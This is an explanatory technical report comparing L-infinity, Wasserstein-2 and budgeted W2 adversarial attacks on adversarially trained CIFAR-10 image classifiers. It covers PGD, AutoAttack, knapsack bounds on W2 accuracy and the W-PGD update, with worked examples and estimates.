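# L-infinity, W2 and budgeted W2 adversarial attacks on robust image classifiers: which is strongest and why

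## Robust image classifiers and how attacks on them are scored

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. The change can be too faint for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fooled GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, with a change about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

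Researchers compare attacks by counting how many images each one makes the classifier mislabel under a stated limit on the size of the change. The usual limit, L-infinity, applies to each image separately and caps the change to any pixel value. A Wasserstein-2 (W2) attack is limited only in its root-mean-square change over a whole set of images, so it can change some images more than others. A budgeted W2 attack approximates this one batch at a time. At the same nominal limit, the W2 attacks usually leave robust networks with lower accuracy than the L-infinity attack does, though how much that means depends on how people score attacks.

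### Images, logits and accuracy

Most of the relevant measurements use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cat, deer and airplane, with 10,000 held back for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network's input is a vector x of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The network turns x into ten scores called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

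Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call "robust accuracy", is the share it still labels correctly under attack. An image that the network mislabels even without an attack counts against both figures. Lower adversarial accuracy means a stronger attack.

The standard L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 is a radius δ of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8 on that scale. A pixel's red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 could become anything from 0 to 11, since values can't go below zero. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) takes such limits from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same.

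At a limit of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each by up to about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues showed how such small changes add up in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average magnitude m and the attacker moves every input by δ in the direction that helps, the score shifts by δmn. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that shift is about 96m.

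### Gradient attacks

The attacks in this report are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs. Full knowledge lets the attacker choose a loss L(x, y), a number that rises as the network does worse on image x with correct label y, and use backpropagation to compute how L changes with each pixel value. Training uses backpropagation too, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

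The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + δ · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The L-infinity attack uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. If g is the gradient of the loss and d the change to the image, the loss rises by roughly the sum of gᵢdᵢ over all the pixel values. Each dᵢ can take any value between −δ and δ, so the sum is largest when dᵢ is +δ wherever gᵢ is positive and −δ wherever it is negative. A pixel value with a tiny gradient therefore changes by as much as one with a large gradient.

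That choice is optimal only if the loss is a straight line over the whole allowed range, which for a deep network it isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

Proj returns the image to the allowed set by clipping any value that is more than δ from its original or outside the range from 0 to 1. With steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, the red value of 120 reaches 128 after four upward steps and stays there unless its gradient changes sign, which moves it back down.

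*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measures how much extra attack steps reduce a network's accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At the same limit of 8/255, FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%.

### The loss matters too

The usual loss is cross-entropy. Writing z for the vector of logits and z_y for the logit of the correct class:

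CE(z, y) = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Its weakness as a guide for attackers is that it depends on the scale of the logits. If a network with three classes outputs logits 6, 4 and 1, and the first class is correct, the probability of the correct class is about 0.88 and the cross-entropy is about 0.13. Multiplying all the logits by ten keeps their order, so every prediction stays the same, but the cross-entropy drops to about two billionths and its gradient nearly vanishes. With larger factors, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the network looks robust although its predictions are the same as before.

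Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss as a remedy:

DLR(z, y) = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_other is the largest logit among the wrong classes, while z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4, and it is still −0.4 after multiplying by ten. It lies between −1 and 0 while the label is right and turns positive once the label is wrong. (W2 attacks use a variant, ReDLR, that stays at zero for misclassified images.)

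Croce and Hein also replaced PGD's fixed step size with an automatic one. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the radius. At set points, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. Over 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, the best fixed-step PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR therefore lowered average accuracy more than switching from fixed to automatic steps.

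### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, from the same paper, runs four attacks in sequence:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, which pushes the image towards up to nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. The user sets no parameters, so nobody can make a defence look good by tuning the attacks badly, whether on purpose or not.

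Carmon and colleagues (2019), Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020) each trained a network whose results show why a single search isn't enough. The figures are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that each network labelled correctly, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for Carmon's network and 0.031 (about 7.9/255) for the others.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
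|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On Carmon's network, the three gradient-based attacks give similar results. Atzmon's network has the scaling problem just described. A cross-entropy search barely lowers its accuracy, but dividing the logits by a constant was enough to reveal its weakness. FAB fails completely on Xiao's network, where random search works best.

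AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 networks with no random component. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the current standard tool for this kind of test.

### What makes a network robust

An ordinary network has almost no resistance to these attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists one with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. In this literature, a "robust" network is one trained to stay accurate under attack, nearly always by adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the current images at each training step and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger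 radii a network can overfit to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and remain defenceless against PGD, so they trained on PGD images instead.

Robustness has a price in clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a toy case in which the inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates between narrow stripes. A classifier that has learned the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can push every input into the neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. Their training method, TRADES, makes the compromise adjustable. In the multi-class form that Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, give, it minimises the average of

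L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output and the maximum runs over all x′ within δ of x. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output that an attacker can cause, and a larger β gives it more weight.

Researchers also get networks to test from RobustBench, which distributes many of the trained models along with their scores. It accepts only networks that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues imposed these rules because defences that break them often make gradient attacks fail without making the network much more robust.

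The top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy. It is a very large network (a WideResNet-94-16) from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust networks on this track in July 2026, the newest from 2024.

Bunzel names a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust. MeanSparse adds an operation to the same WideResNet and has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so MeanSparse is second in its ranking.

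### Two senses of "stronger"

An attack may be called stronger because of its threat model or its search. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Raising the radius from 8/255 to 10/255 enlarges this set, so the true adversarial accuracy can only fall or stay the same. The search is the algorithm that looks for a damaging change within the set. Going from seven PGD steps to twenty improves the search but does not change the true adversarial accuracy.

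For L-infinity attacks, true adversarial accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly under every allowed change. Checking every change is computationally intractable for a large network, so accuracy is measured by running attacks that search for a change that causes a wrong label. If an attack finds one, the image is not safe. If it finds none, the image may be safe or the search may have been poor. Measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true accuracy. Xiao's network had a reported adversarial accuracy of 52.4%, which fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and then to 7.40% with more restarts of Square Attack.

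Certification methods prove for some images that no allowed change can cause a misclassification, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Occasionally this is close to the upper bound given by attacks. One network on the leaderboard has 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The most accurate robust networks usually have no tight lower bound, so their robust accuracy can only be estimated from the best attack so far.

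Differences in search quality can distort a comparison between attacks with different threat models. Suppose a network's true adversarial accuracy is 55% under a narrow threat model and 45% under a wider one that contains it. A good search of the narrow set might measure 56%, and a poor search of the wider set 60%. A reader would conclude that the extra freedom is harmless, when it actually lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. W2 attacks are prone to this mistake because their threat model contains the L-infinity one at the same radius and their search algorithms are much newer.

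*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) scores the L-infinity threat with 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy instead of AutoAttack. On Carmon's network, even a self-tuning version of PGD left accuracy about two percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. Some of the gap between a W2 score and a PGD score may therefore come from PGD missing images that a stronger L-infinity attack would cause the network to misclassify.

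## What a W2 attacker may do, and why that breaks more images

An L-infinity limit of 8/255 applies to each image separately. If the network mislabels one image after a change of only 1/255 but still labels another correctly after a change of 30/255, the attacker can't use what is left over from the first image on the second. A W2 limit applies to the whole set of images at once, so the attacker can change the first image less and the second one more.

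### The distance between two sets of images

Such a limit needs a measure of how far the attacked set is from the original set. The Wasserstein distance supplies one. Pair each original image with an image from the attacked set, measure the gap within each pair, and average the gaps. With N images and a gap of dᵢ for image i, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p = min over all pairings of ( (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

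For p = 2, the distance is the root-mean-square gap. As p grows, the largest gaps dominate the average, and for p = ∞ the distance is the largest gap under the pairing that makes that gap smallest.

The attacker can't change an image's label. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, and Bai and colleagues both make the distance between two images infinite if their labels differ. Otherwise an attacker could relabel a picture of a cat as "dog" and count the network's correct answer as a mistake.

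Because the W2 distance is a minimum over pairings, swapping two cat pictures in the test set gives a distance of zero, since the set still contains the same images. The network's accuracy doesn't change either, so the attacker gains nothing. In practice, Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own altered version, because finding the best pairing takes too much computation. This can only overstate the distance, so an attack that is within the limit by their measure is also within it by the true distance.

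With that pairing, a W2 limit of δ becomes a shared allowance:

d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N² ≤ Nδ²

For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the attacker has a total budget of 10,000δ², with no separate limit on any one image. At δ = 8/255, turning a black pixel white is a change of about 32δ and uses about 1,016δ² of the budget, so the attacker could completely replace nine images if the rest stayed untouched. That would be a poor use of the budget, since it would break at most nine images.

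The idea of setting one limit on the changes to a whole set of images comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which aims for good results on every data distribution close to the observed one. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, give a reason to want this for image classifiers. If the full population of images lies within a Wasserstein distance ε₁ of the training set, a network that withstands Wasserstein attacks of radius ε₁ + ε₂ on the training set also withstands pointwise attacks of radius ε₂ on the population.

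Adding more images does little to reduce ε₁. Bai and colleagues use a bound on the expected distance between a sample and its population. The bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of images in the sample and n is the number of pixel values in each image. With n = 3,072, halving the bound requires 2^3,072 times as many images. The W2 limit therefore makes more sense as a stress test than as a model of ordinary sampling error.

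### The order and the ground norm

The definition contains two separate choices. The order p determines how the attacker may share the total change among images. The ground norm determines how to measure the change to a single image, that is, each gap dᵢ. Bai and colleagues call these "image-wise" and "pixel-wise" flexibility, and they test all four combinations of 2 and ∞:

| | Ground norm L-infinity: largest change to any pixel value | Ground norm L2: square root of the summed squared changes |
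|---|---|---|
| Order ∞: same cap on every image | The usual L-infinity attack | The usual L2 attack |
| Order 2: cap on the root-mean-square over images | The W2 attack compared here | A W2 attack with an L2 ground norm |

The "2" means different things in L2 and W2. An L2 attack limits the sum of squared pixel changes within each image, with the same limit for every image. A W2 attack limits the average, across images, of the squared size of each image's change. With an L-infinity ground norm, that size is the largest change to any pixel value, so the attack never adds up pixel changes.

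The ground norm strongly affects how much an attacker can change an image within a given budget. Changing one pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 and changing all 3,072 of them by 8/255 are equally large in the L-infinity norm, but their sizes in the L2 norm are about 0.03 and 1.74. With an L-infinity ground norm, an attacker who has changed one pixel value by 8/255 can therefore change all the others by as much without using any more of the budget. Bai and colleagues roughly equate an L2 change of 1/2 with a change of 4/255 to a third of the pixel values.

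The order p controls how steeply an image's use of the budget rises with the size of its change. Doubling the change multiplies that use by 2ᵖ, which is 2 for order 1, 4 for order 2 and 128 for order 7. At order 100, a change of 1.1δ would use nearly 14,000 times the average budget per image, while a change of 0.9δ would use almost none. Staib and Jegelka saw the budget become more like a uniform cap as the order rose when they trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They set an overall limit of 0.1 and let the training attack divide it among the images. As they raised the order from 2 to 3, 4 and 7, the sizes of the changes to individual images clustered more closely around 0.1.

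### Moving images and moving pixel mass

The phrase "Wasserstein adversarial examples" usually refers to a different attack, which moves brightness between the pixels of a single image. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) scales each image's pixel values to sum to one. It then measures the distance between two images by the least movement of brightness needed to turn one into the other, with longer moves counting more. A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel.

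Wong and colleagues use a six-pixel picture to show how this differs from L-infinity. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right is a small change in their measure because the brightness doesn't move far, but it is as large as possible in L-infinity because some pixels go all the way from dark to light. Turning every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in L-infinity but a large one in their measure, because brightness has to move halfway across the picture.

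Robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to the other. At a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. It reduced the accuracy of a network with certified L-infinity training only from 66% to 61%.

In terms of the table above, the attack of Wong and colleagues has order ∞, since every image has the same cap, and the Wasserstein distance serves as the ground norm. Although the W2 attack shares the Wasserstein name and the same mathematics, it moves whole images through the space of possible pictures, and its limit applies to the collection as a whole.

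### The L-infinity attack as a special case

Every attack that meets the L-infinity limit also meets the W2 limit at the same radius. If no image changes by more than δ, then pairing each image with its own altered version makes every dᵢ at most δ, so the square root of the average dᵢ² is also at most δ. A better pairing could only reduce this distance.

An attack can stay within the W2 allowance and still exceed the L-infinity limit. If an attacker changes one image out of four by 2δ and leaves the other three alone, the average squared change is 4δ²/4 = δ². This uses exactly the W2 allowance, but the change to that one image is above the L-infinity limit.

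At order ∞, the Wasserstein and pointwise limits allow the same damage. If W∞ is at most δ, some pairing keeps every attacked image within δ of an original with the same label, so a pointwise attacker could have produced each attacked image. The converse follows from the argument above, with the largest gap in place of the average. This is why some papers write W∞ for the ordinary pointwise limit.

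Staib and Jegelka prove the general statement in their Proposition 3.1. For any loss and any order from 1 to ∞, a Wasserstein attacker can cause at least as high an average loss as a pointwise attacker with the same radius, and at order ∞ the two maximum losses are equal. If the loss is 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each correct one, it follows that true accuracy under W2 is never above true accuracy under L-infinity at the same radius. An average of order p never falls as p increases, so any attack allowed by a limit of order 3 is also allowed by the same limit of order 2, and any allowed at order 2 is also allowed at order 1.

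The proposition requires the same radius and ground norm for both threat models, and it concerns true accuracy, not the accuracy a particular search measures. Bai and colleagues cite it when they call the finite-order threat model "strictly stronger". The set of permitted changes is strictly larger, but whether accuracy also falls depends on how far the images are from being misclassified.

### Breaking the cheapest images first

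*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) defines an image's distance to misclassification as the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it. Here, rᵢ is this distance for image i, measured in the L-infinity norm. If the classifier already mislabels the image, rᵢ = 0.

These distances are the only information about the network needed to compute its true accuracy under either threat model. Under the pointwise attack, accuracy is the share of images with rᵢ above δ, and how far above δ makes no difference.

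The best W2 attacker breaks the correctly labelled images with the smallest distances rᵢ first. Breaking image i takes a change of at least rᵢ, which uses rᵢ² of the attacker's allowance. A smaller change doesn't break the image, and a larger one wastes allowance. Each correctly labelled image that the attacker breaks lowers accuracy by the same amount, 1/N, so an attacker who had broken an image with a larger distance and left one with a smaller distance alone could swap them for the same drop in accuracy and have allowance left over.

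Take four images with distances 0, 0.5δ, 1.2δ and 1.4δ. The total W2 allowance is 4δ².

| Image | Distance | Cost of breaking it | Running total | Pointwise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | Already wrong |
| B | 0.5δ | 0.25δ² | 0.25δ² | Breaks it |
| C | 1.2δ | 1.44δ² | 1.69δ² | Fails |
| D | 1.4δ | 1.96δ² | 3.65δ² | Fails |

The pointwise attack leaves 50% accuracy and the W2 attack leaves 0%. A pointwise attacker who changes every image by the full δ also uses 4δ² in total, but image A needed none of its share, image B needed only a quarter, and the shares of images C and D were too small to change their classification.

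Bai and colleagues describe the W2 attacker as changing images near the decision boundary only slightly and those farther away more. For an ideal attacker, this is true only up to the distance at which it uses up the total perturbation it is allowed. It leaves all images beyond that distance unchanged.

### The knapsack problem

Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that buying the cheapest images first is optimal among all attacks within the Wasserstein limit, including those that rearrange the pairing. Their result covers any cost that is zero only for an unchanged image (plus a technical continuity condition), so using the squared distance gives the W2 case. Let vᵢ be the share of the data set's total weight that the attacker moves from image i to a misclassified version of it. The attacker's problem is then to

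maximise Σᵢ vᵢ, subject to Σᵢ rᵢ²vᵢ ≤ δ² and 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1/N

This is a fractional knapsack problem, where the goal is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable mix of divisible goods. The solution is to take the goods with the most value per unit of capacity first, until the bag is full. Here all images have equal value, so the attacker starts with those that need the least of the budget.

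"Fractional" means that the attacker may break part of an image. If image D in the example had a distance of 1.6δ, breaking it fully would use 2.56δ² of the budget, but only 2.31δ² would remain after images A, B and C. The attacker could then put about 90% of D's weight on a misclassified version and leave 10% on the original, for an accuracy of about 2.4%. If images were indivisible, accuracy would be 25%. But the solution splits at most one image, so on a test set of 10,000, ignoring the split changes accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

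For a large set it is convenient to write F(t) for the share of images whose distance is at most t. The attacker breaks everything up to a threshold t, which satisfies

∫₀ᵗ r² dF(r) = δ²

and the accuracy that remains is 1 − F(t). If the whole set costs less than δ² per image, accuracy is zero. If many images lie at exactly the threshold distance, the attacker breaks as many of them as the allowance covers.

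Ho-Nguyen and Wright also give an equivalent form, which for W2 reads

highest error = min over λ > 0 of { λδ² + average of max(0, 1 − λrᵢ²) }

The number λ acts as an exchange rate between allowance and broken images. Breaking image i is worthwhile if λrᵢ² is below 1, that is, if rᵢ is below the threshold t = 1/√λ.

A third version is easier to apply mentally. The attacker can break a share ρ of the images if ρ times the mean squared distance to misclassification, taken over the closest share ρ, is no more than δ². For example, two imaginary networks each have half their images at distance 0.9δ. The other half are at 1.05δ in the first network and 3δ in the second. Pointwise accuracy is 50% for both. An ideal W2 attack reduces the first network's accuracy to 0%, because the mean squared distance over all its images is 0.96δ². The second network keeps 43%. Unlike pointwise accuracy, W2 accuracy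 depends on how far the images that survive a pointwise attack are from being misclassified.

All this assumes that the attacker knows the distances. Le and colleagues point out that the allocation is easy once the distances are known, but computing them exactly can be difficult for nonlinear classifiers. Real W2 attacks have to estimate the distances or do without them, so the knapsack solution gives the lowest accuracy that any W2 attack could cause.

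### When the extra freedom helps

The W2 attacker's advantage over the pointwise attacker is largest when many images lie just beyond δ. If every image must be moved 1.25δ to be broken, the pointwise attacker breaks none. Breaking one image uses 1.5625δ² of the W2 attacker's total allowance, so an average allowance of δ² per image is enough to break 1/1.5625, or 64%, of them. At the same distance, an attacker under a limit of order 1 would break 80%, and one under a limit of order 7 would break 21%.

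If every image is within δ of the decision boundary, the pointwise attack already breaks them all and the W2 attacker can't improve on it. A network without adversarial training is close to this case, so a W2 attack is informative only on networks with some robustness.

The W2 attacker's advantage nearly disappears if the surviving images are very far from the decision boundary. Suppose the network already mislabels half the images and the other half are 10δ from the boundary. The pointwise attack leaves accuracy at 50%. The W2 attacker can use its entire allowance on the distant half, but each image there uses 100δ², so the attacker can break only one in every hundred images of the full set, which lowers accuracy to 49%.

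For the cases in between, a simple bound gives the minimum share of additional images that the W2 attacker can break. Let A be the accuracy that remains after the pointwise attack. Breaking the images that the pointwise attack breaks uses at most (1 − A)δ² of the W2 budget, averaged over the whole set, which leaves at least Aδ². If each remaining image can be broken by a perturbation of size at most kδ, it uses at most k²δ², so the attacker can break at least 1/k² of the remaining images. That is 44% of them for k = 1.5, 25% for k = 2 and 11% for k = 3.

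### An estimate for Carmon's network

Published pointwise results are enough to apply this to a real network. For Carmon's network, Bai and colleagues report 84.59% accuracy at 2/255 and 77.87% at 4/255, in addition to the 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% at 8/255 already given. The difference between successive accuracies is the share of images whose distances fall in that interval. For example, 84.59 − 77.87 = 6.72% of the images withstood the attack at 2/255 but not the one at 4/255.

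The following calculation is this report's own estimate. We first assume that distances are spread evenly within each interval. For an interval from a to b, the mean squared distance is then (a² + ab + b²)/3. We use this to calculate what share of the W2 allowance at δ = 8/255 an attacker needs to break every image in the interval.

| Distance to misclassification | Share of images | Share of W2 allowance needed |
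|---|---|---|
| 0 (already misclassified) | 10.31% | 0% |
| 0 to 2/255 | 5.10% | 0.1% |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 6.72% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 to 8/255 | 18.34% | 10.7% |
| Above 8/255 | 59.53% | Unknown |

A W2 attacker can break every image that the pointwise attack breaks with about 12% of the allowance. A pointwise attacker who changes every image by the full 8/255 uses all of it for the same result. About 60% of that attacker's total goes to images that survive anyway, 10% to images that the network already mislabels, and 18% to larger changes than necessary. The W2 attacker's advantage on this network therefore comes mostly from skipping images that an 8/255 change can't break and using their share of the allowance on other images.

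How many more images the attacker can break with the remaining 88% of the allowance depends on the distances above 8/255, which cannot be worked out from the four accuracies. The second assumption is therefore that images continue at the same density as between 4/255 and 8/255, or about 4.6% of the set for each further 1/255. The attacker then uses up the allowance at a threshold of about 16/255, after breaking another 37% of the images and reducing accuracy to about 22%.

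This figure depends heavily on the density beyond 8/255. Halving the assumed density gives an estimate of 32%, and doubling it gives 11%. Errors in the pointwise measurements matter less. To save computation, Bai and colleagues used AutoAttack only at 8/255 and 50 steps of PGD at the two smaller radii, where PGD may have missed some images that could be broken. If it missed 1% of the set at 4/255, the estimate would rise by less than one percentage point.

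At smaller W2 radii the estimate needs less guesswork. For δ = 2/255 the threshold is about 6.5/255, which is inside the range that the pointwise attacks covered, so the only remaining assumption is that distances are spread evenly within each interval. An upper bound on accuracy doesn't need that assumption. If a pointwise attack broke an image at some radius, the image's distance is at most that radius. Placing each distance at the far end of its interval therefore gives the largest budget that breaking these images could require, and even then an ideal W2 attacker could lower accuracy to the figures in the last column.

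| Radius | Pointwise accuracy, measured | Ideal W2 accuracy, estimated | Ideal W2 accuracy, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 84.59% | 66% | 73.6% |
| 4/255 | 77.87% | 49% | 59.5% |
| 8/255 | 59.53% | 22% | 59.5% |

A W2 attacker with a radius of 4/255 can therefore break every image that AutoAttack broke at 8/255, however the distances are spread. If they are spread evenly, a W2 radius of about 2.7/255 is enough.

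The advantage of W2 is also proportionally greater at small radii. The estimated accuracy loss under W2 is about 2.2 times the pointwise loss at 8/255 and 4.6 times at 2/255. The integral above explains the trend. If the distances have a constant density f near zero, a pointwise attack breaks a share fδ of the images. For W2, the threshold t satisfies ft³/3 = δ², so the share is ft = (3f²δ²)^(1/3). Dividing δ by eight therefore divides the pointwise loss by eight but the W2 loss by only four.

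The W2 attack that Bai and colleagues ran on this network left 77.02% accuracy at 2/255, 66.59% at 4/255 and 46.32% at 8/255. The first two figures are above the upper bounds, so the attack certainly missed images that can be broken within those radii. At 8/255 the bound is too loose to show this, but the estimate of 22% suggests that the attack missed many images there too.

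## How the W2 attack is computed

An attacker doesn't know in advance how far each image is from being misclassified, so it can't directly apply the rule of changing the closest images first. Bai and colleagues instead maximise the average loss rather than the number of errors. The gradient of the loss shows how much a small change to each image would raise the loss, which is enough to divide the allowance among the images.

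Earlier Wasserstein methods usually fixed the exchange rate λ from the knapsack problem in advance. Each λ is right for some radius, but the attacker doesn't know which one. The gradient method instead starts from a given radius δ.

### The sensitivity theorem

Let V(δ) be the highest average loss that an attacker can cause within a Wasserstein distance of δ, so that V(0) is the average loss on the unaltered images. For small δ,

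V(δ) = V(0) + δΥ + o(δ)

where o(δ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with δ as δ shrinks to zero. The slope Υ (a capital upsilon) is the sensitivity. For W2 with the L-infinity ground norm it is

Υ = ( (1/N) Σᵢ Gᵢ² )^(1/2)

Here Gᵢ is the L1 norm of the loss gradient at image i (the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's 3,072 entries). Υ is the root-mean-square of these norms over the N images.

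The theorem comes from Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*. They study how far the solution of an optimisation problem shifts when the data distribution is slightly wrong, with examples from option pricing and regression. They also propose Υ as a measure of a neural network's robustness that is independent of any attack algorithm.

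Bai and colleagues assume that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that changing an image by a distance d changes its loss by at most a fixed multiple of d. An attacker therefore gains little by moving a tiny share of the images a long way. Under W2, moving a share m of the images by a distance D uses mD² of the allowance δ², so m is at most δ²/D². The gain is then at most a multiple of δ²/D, which is negligible compared with δ when δ is small.

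This protection disappears at order 1. Bartl and colleagues give an example in which all the data are at 0, the loss is x² and values must stay between −1 and 1. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the formula gives no increase in loss proportional to δ. But an attacker with an order-1 allowance of δ can move a share δ of the data to 1, which raises the average loss by δ.

The original theorem also requires a differentiable loss and a strictly convex gradient norm. The L1 norm isn't strictly convex, and for many networks the loss has no gradient at some points. Neither problem is serious for a finite set of images, because the derivation below works for the L1 norm and requires a gradient only at the images themselves.

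### Dividing the allowance by gradient

If the attacker may change each pixel value in image i by up to dᵢ, the best first-order change is the FGSM step, which raises the loss by dᵢGᵢ.

The attacker then has to choose the sizes dᵢ:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢGᵢ, subject to (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ² ≤ δ²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds an average of products by the product of two root-mean-squares:

(1/N) Σᵢ dᵢGᵢ ≤ ( (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ² )^(1/2) · ( (1/N) Σᵢ Gᵢ² )^(1/2) ≤ δΥ

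Both inequalities become equalities when the changes are proportional to the gradient norms and use the whole allowance. The best first-order attack is therefore

dᵢ = δ · Gᵢ/Υ

Suppose two images have gradient norms 1 and 3. Then Υ = √((1 + 9)/2) = √5, or about 2.24, and the changes are 0.45δ and 1.34δ. Their squares, 0.2δ² and 1.8δ², add up to the full allowance of 2δ². The average loss rises by 2.24δ. Changing both images by δ would raise it by 2δ. Putting the full allowance into the steeper image would raise it by 2.12δ, which is less than 2.24δ because a change uses up the allowance in proportion to its square.

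The example also shows how much W2 gains over a pointwise attack to first order. The pointwise slope is the average of the gradient norms, here 2, and the W2 slope is their root-mean-square. The two are equal if every image has the same gradient norm. Otherwise the W2 slope is larger, and the gap grows as the norms become more unequal.

For a general order p above 1, with q = p/(p − 1), the same argument with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

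dᵢ = δ · (Gᵢ/Υ)^(q−1), where Υ = ( (1/N) Σᵢ Gᵢ^q )^(1/q)

For the two images, the results are:

| Order p | Exponent q − 1 | Υ | Change where G = 1 | Change where G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45δ | 1.34δ |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2.13 | 0.69δ | 1.19δ |
| 7 | 1/6 | 2.04 | 0.89δ | 1.07δ |
| ∞ | 0 | 2 | δ | δ |

At order ∞ the exponent is zero, so the attack reduces to FGSM and changes every image with a nonzero gradient by δ, regardless of the gradient's size.

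### The W-PGD update

The theorem gives a one-step attack. For a stronger one, Bai and colleagues take many small steps and recompute the gradients after each, as PGD does. For W2 with the L-infinity ground norm, the update is

xᵢ ← Proj( xᵢ + α · (Gᵢ/Υ) · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ)) )

This attack is called W-PGD. Its step size α is the radius divided by the number of steps, times a user-set constant. The main experiments used 50 steps.

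Dividing by Υ makes the root-mean-square size of the changes in one step exactly α before projection, whatever the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies every Gᵢ and Υ by ten, so the steps stay the same. The size of each image's change before projection therefore depends on how large its Gᵢ is relative to those of the other images.

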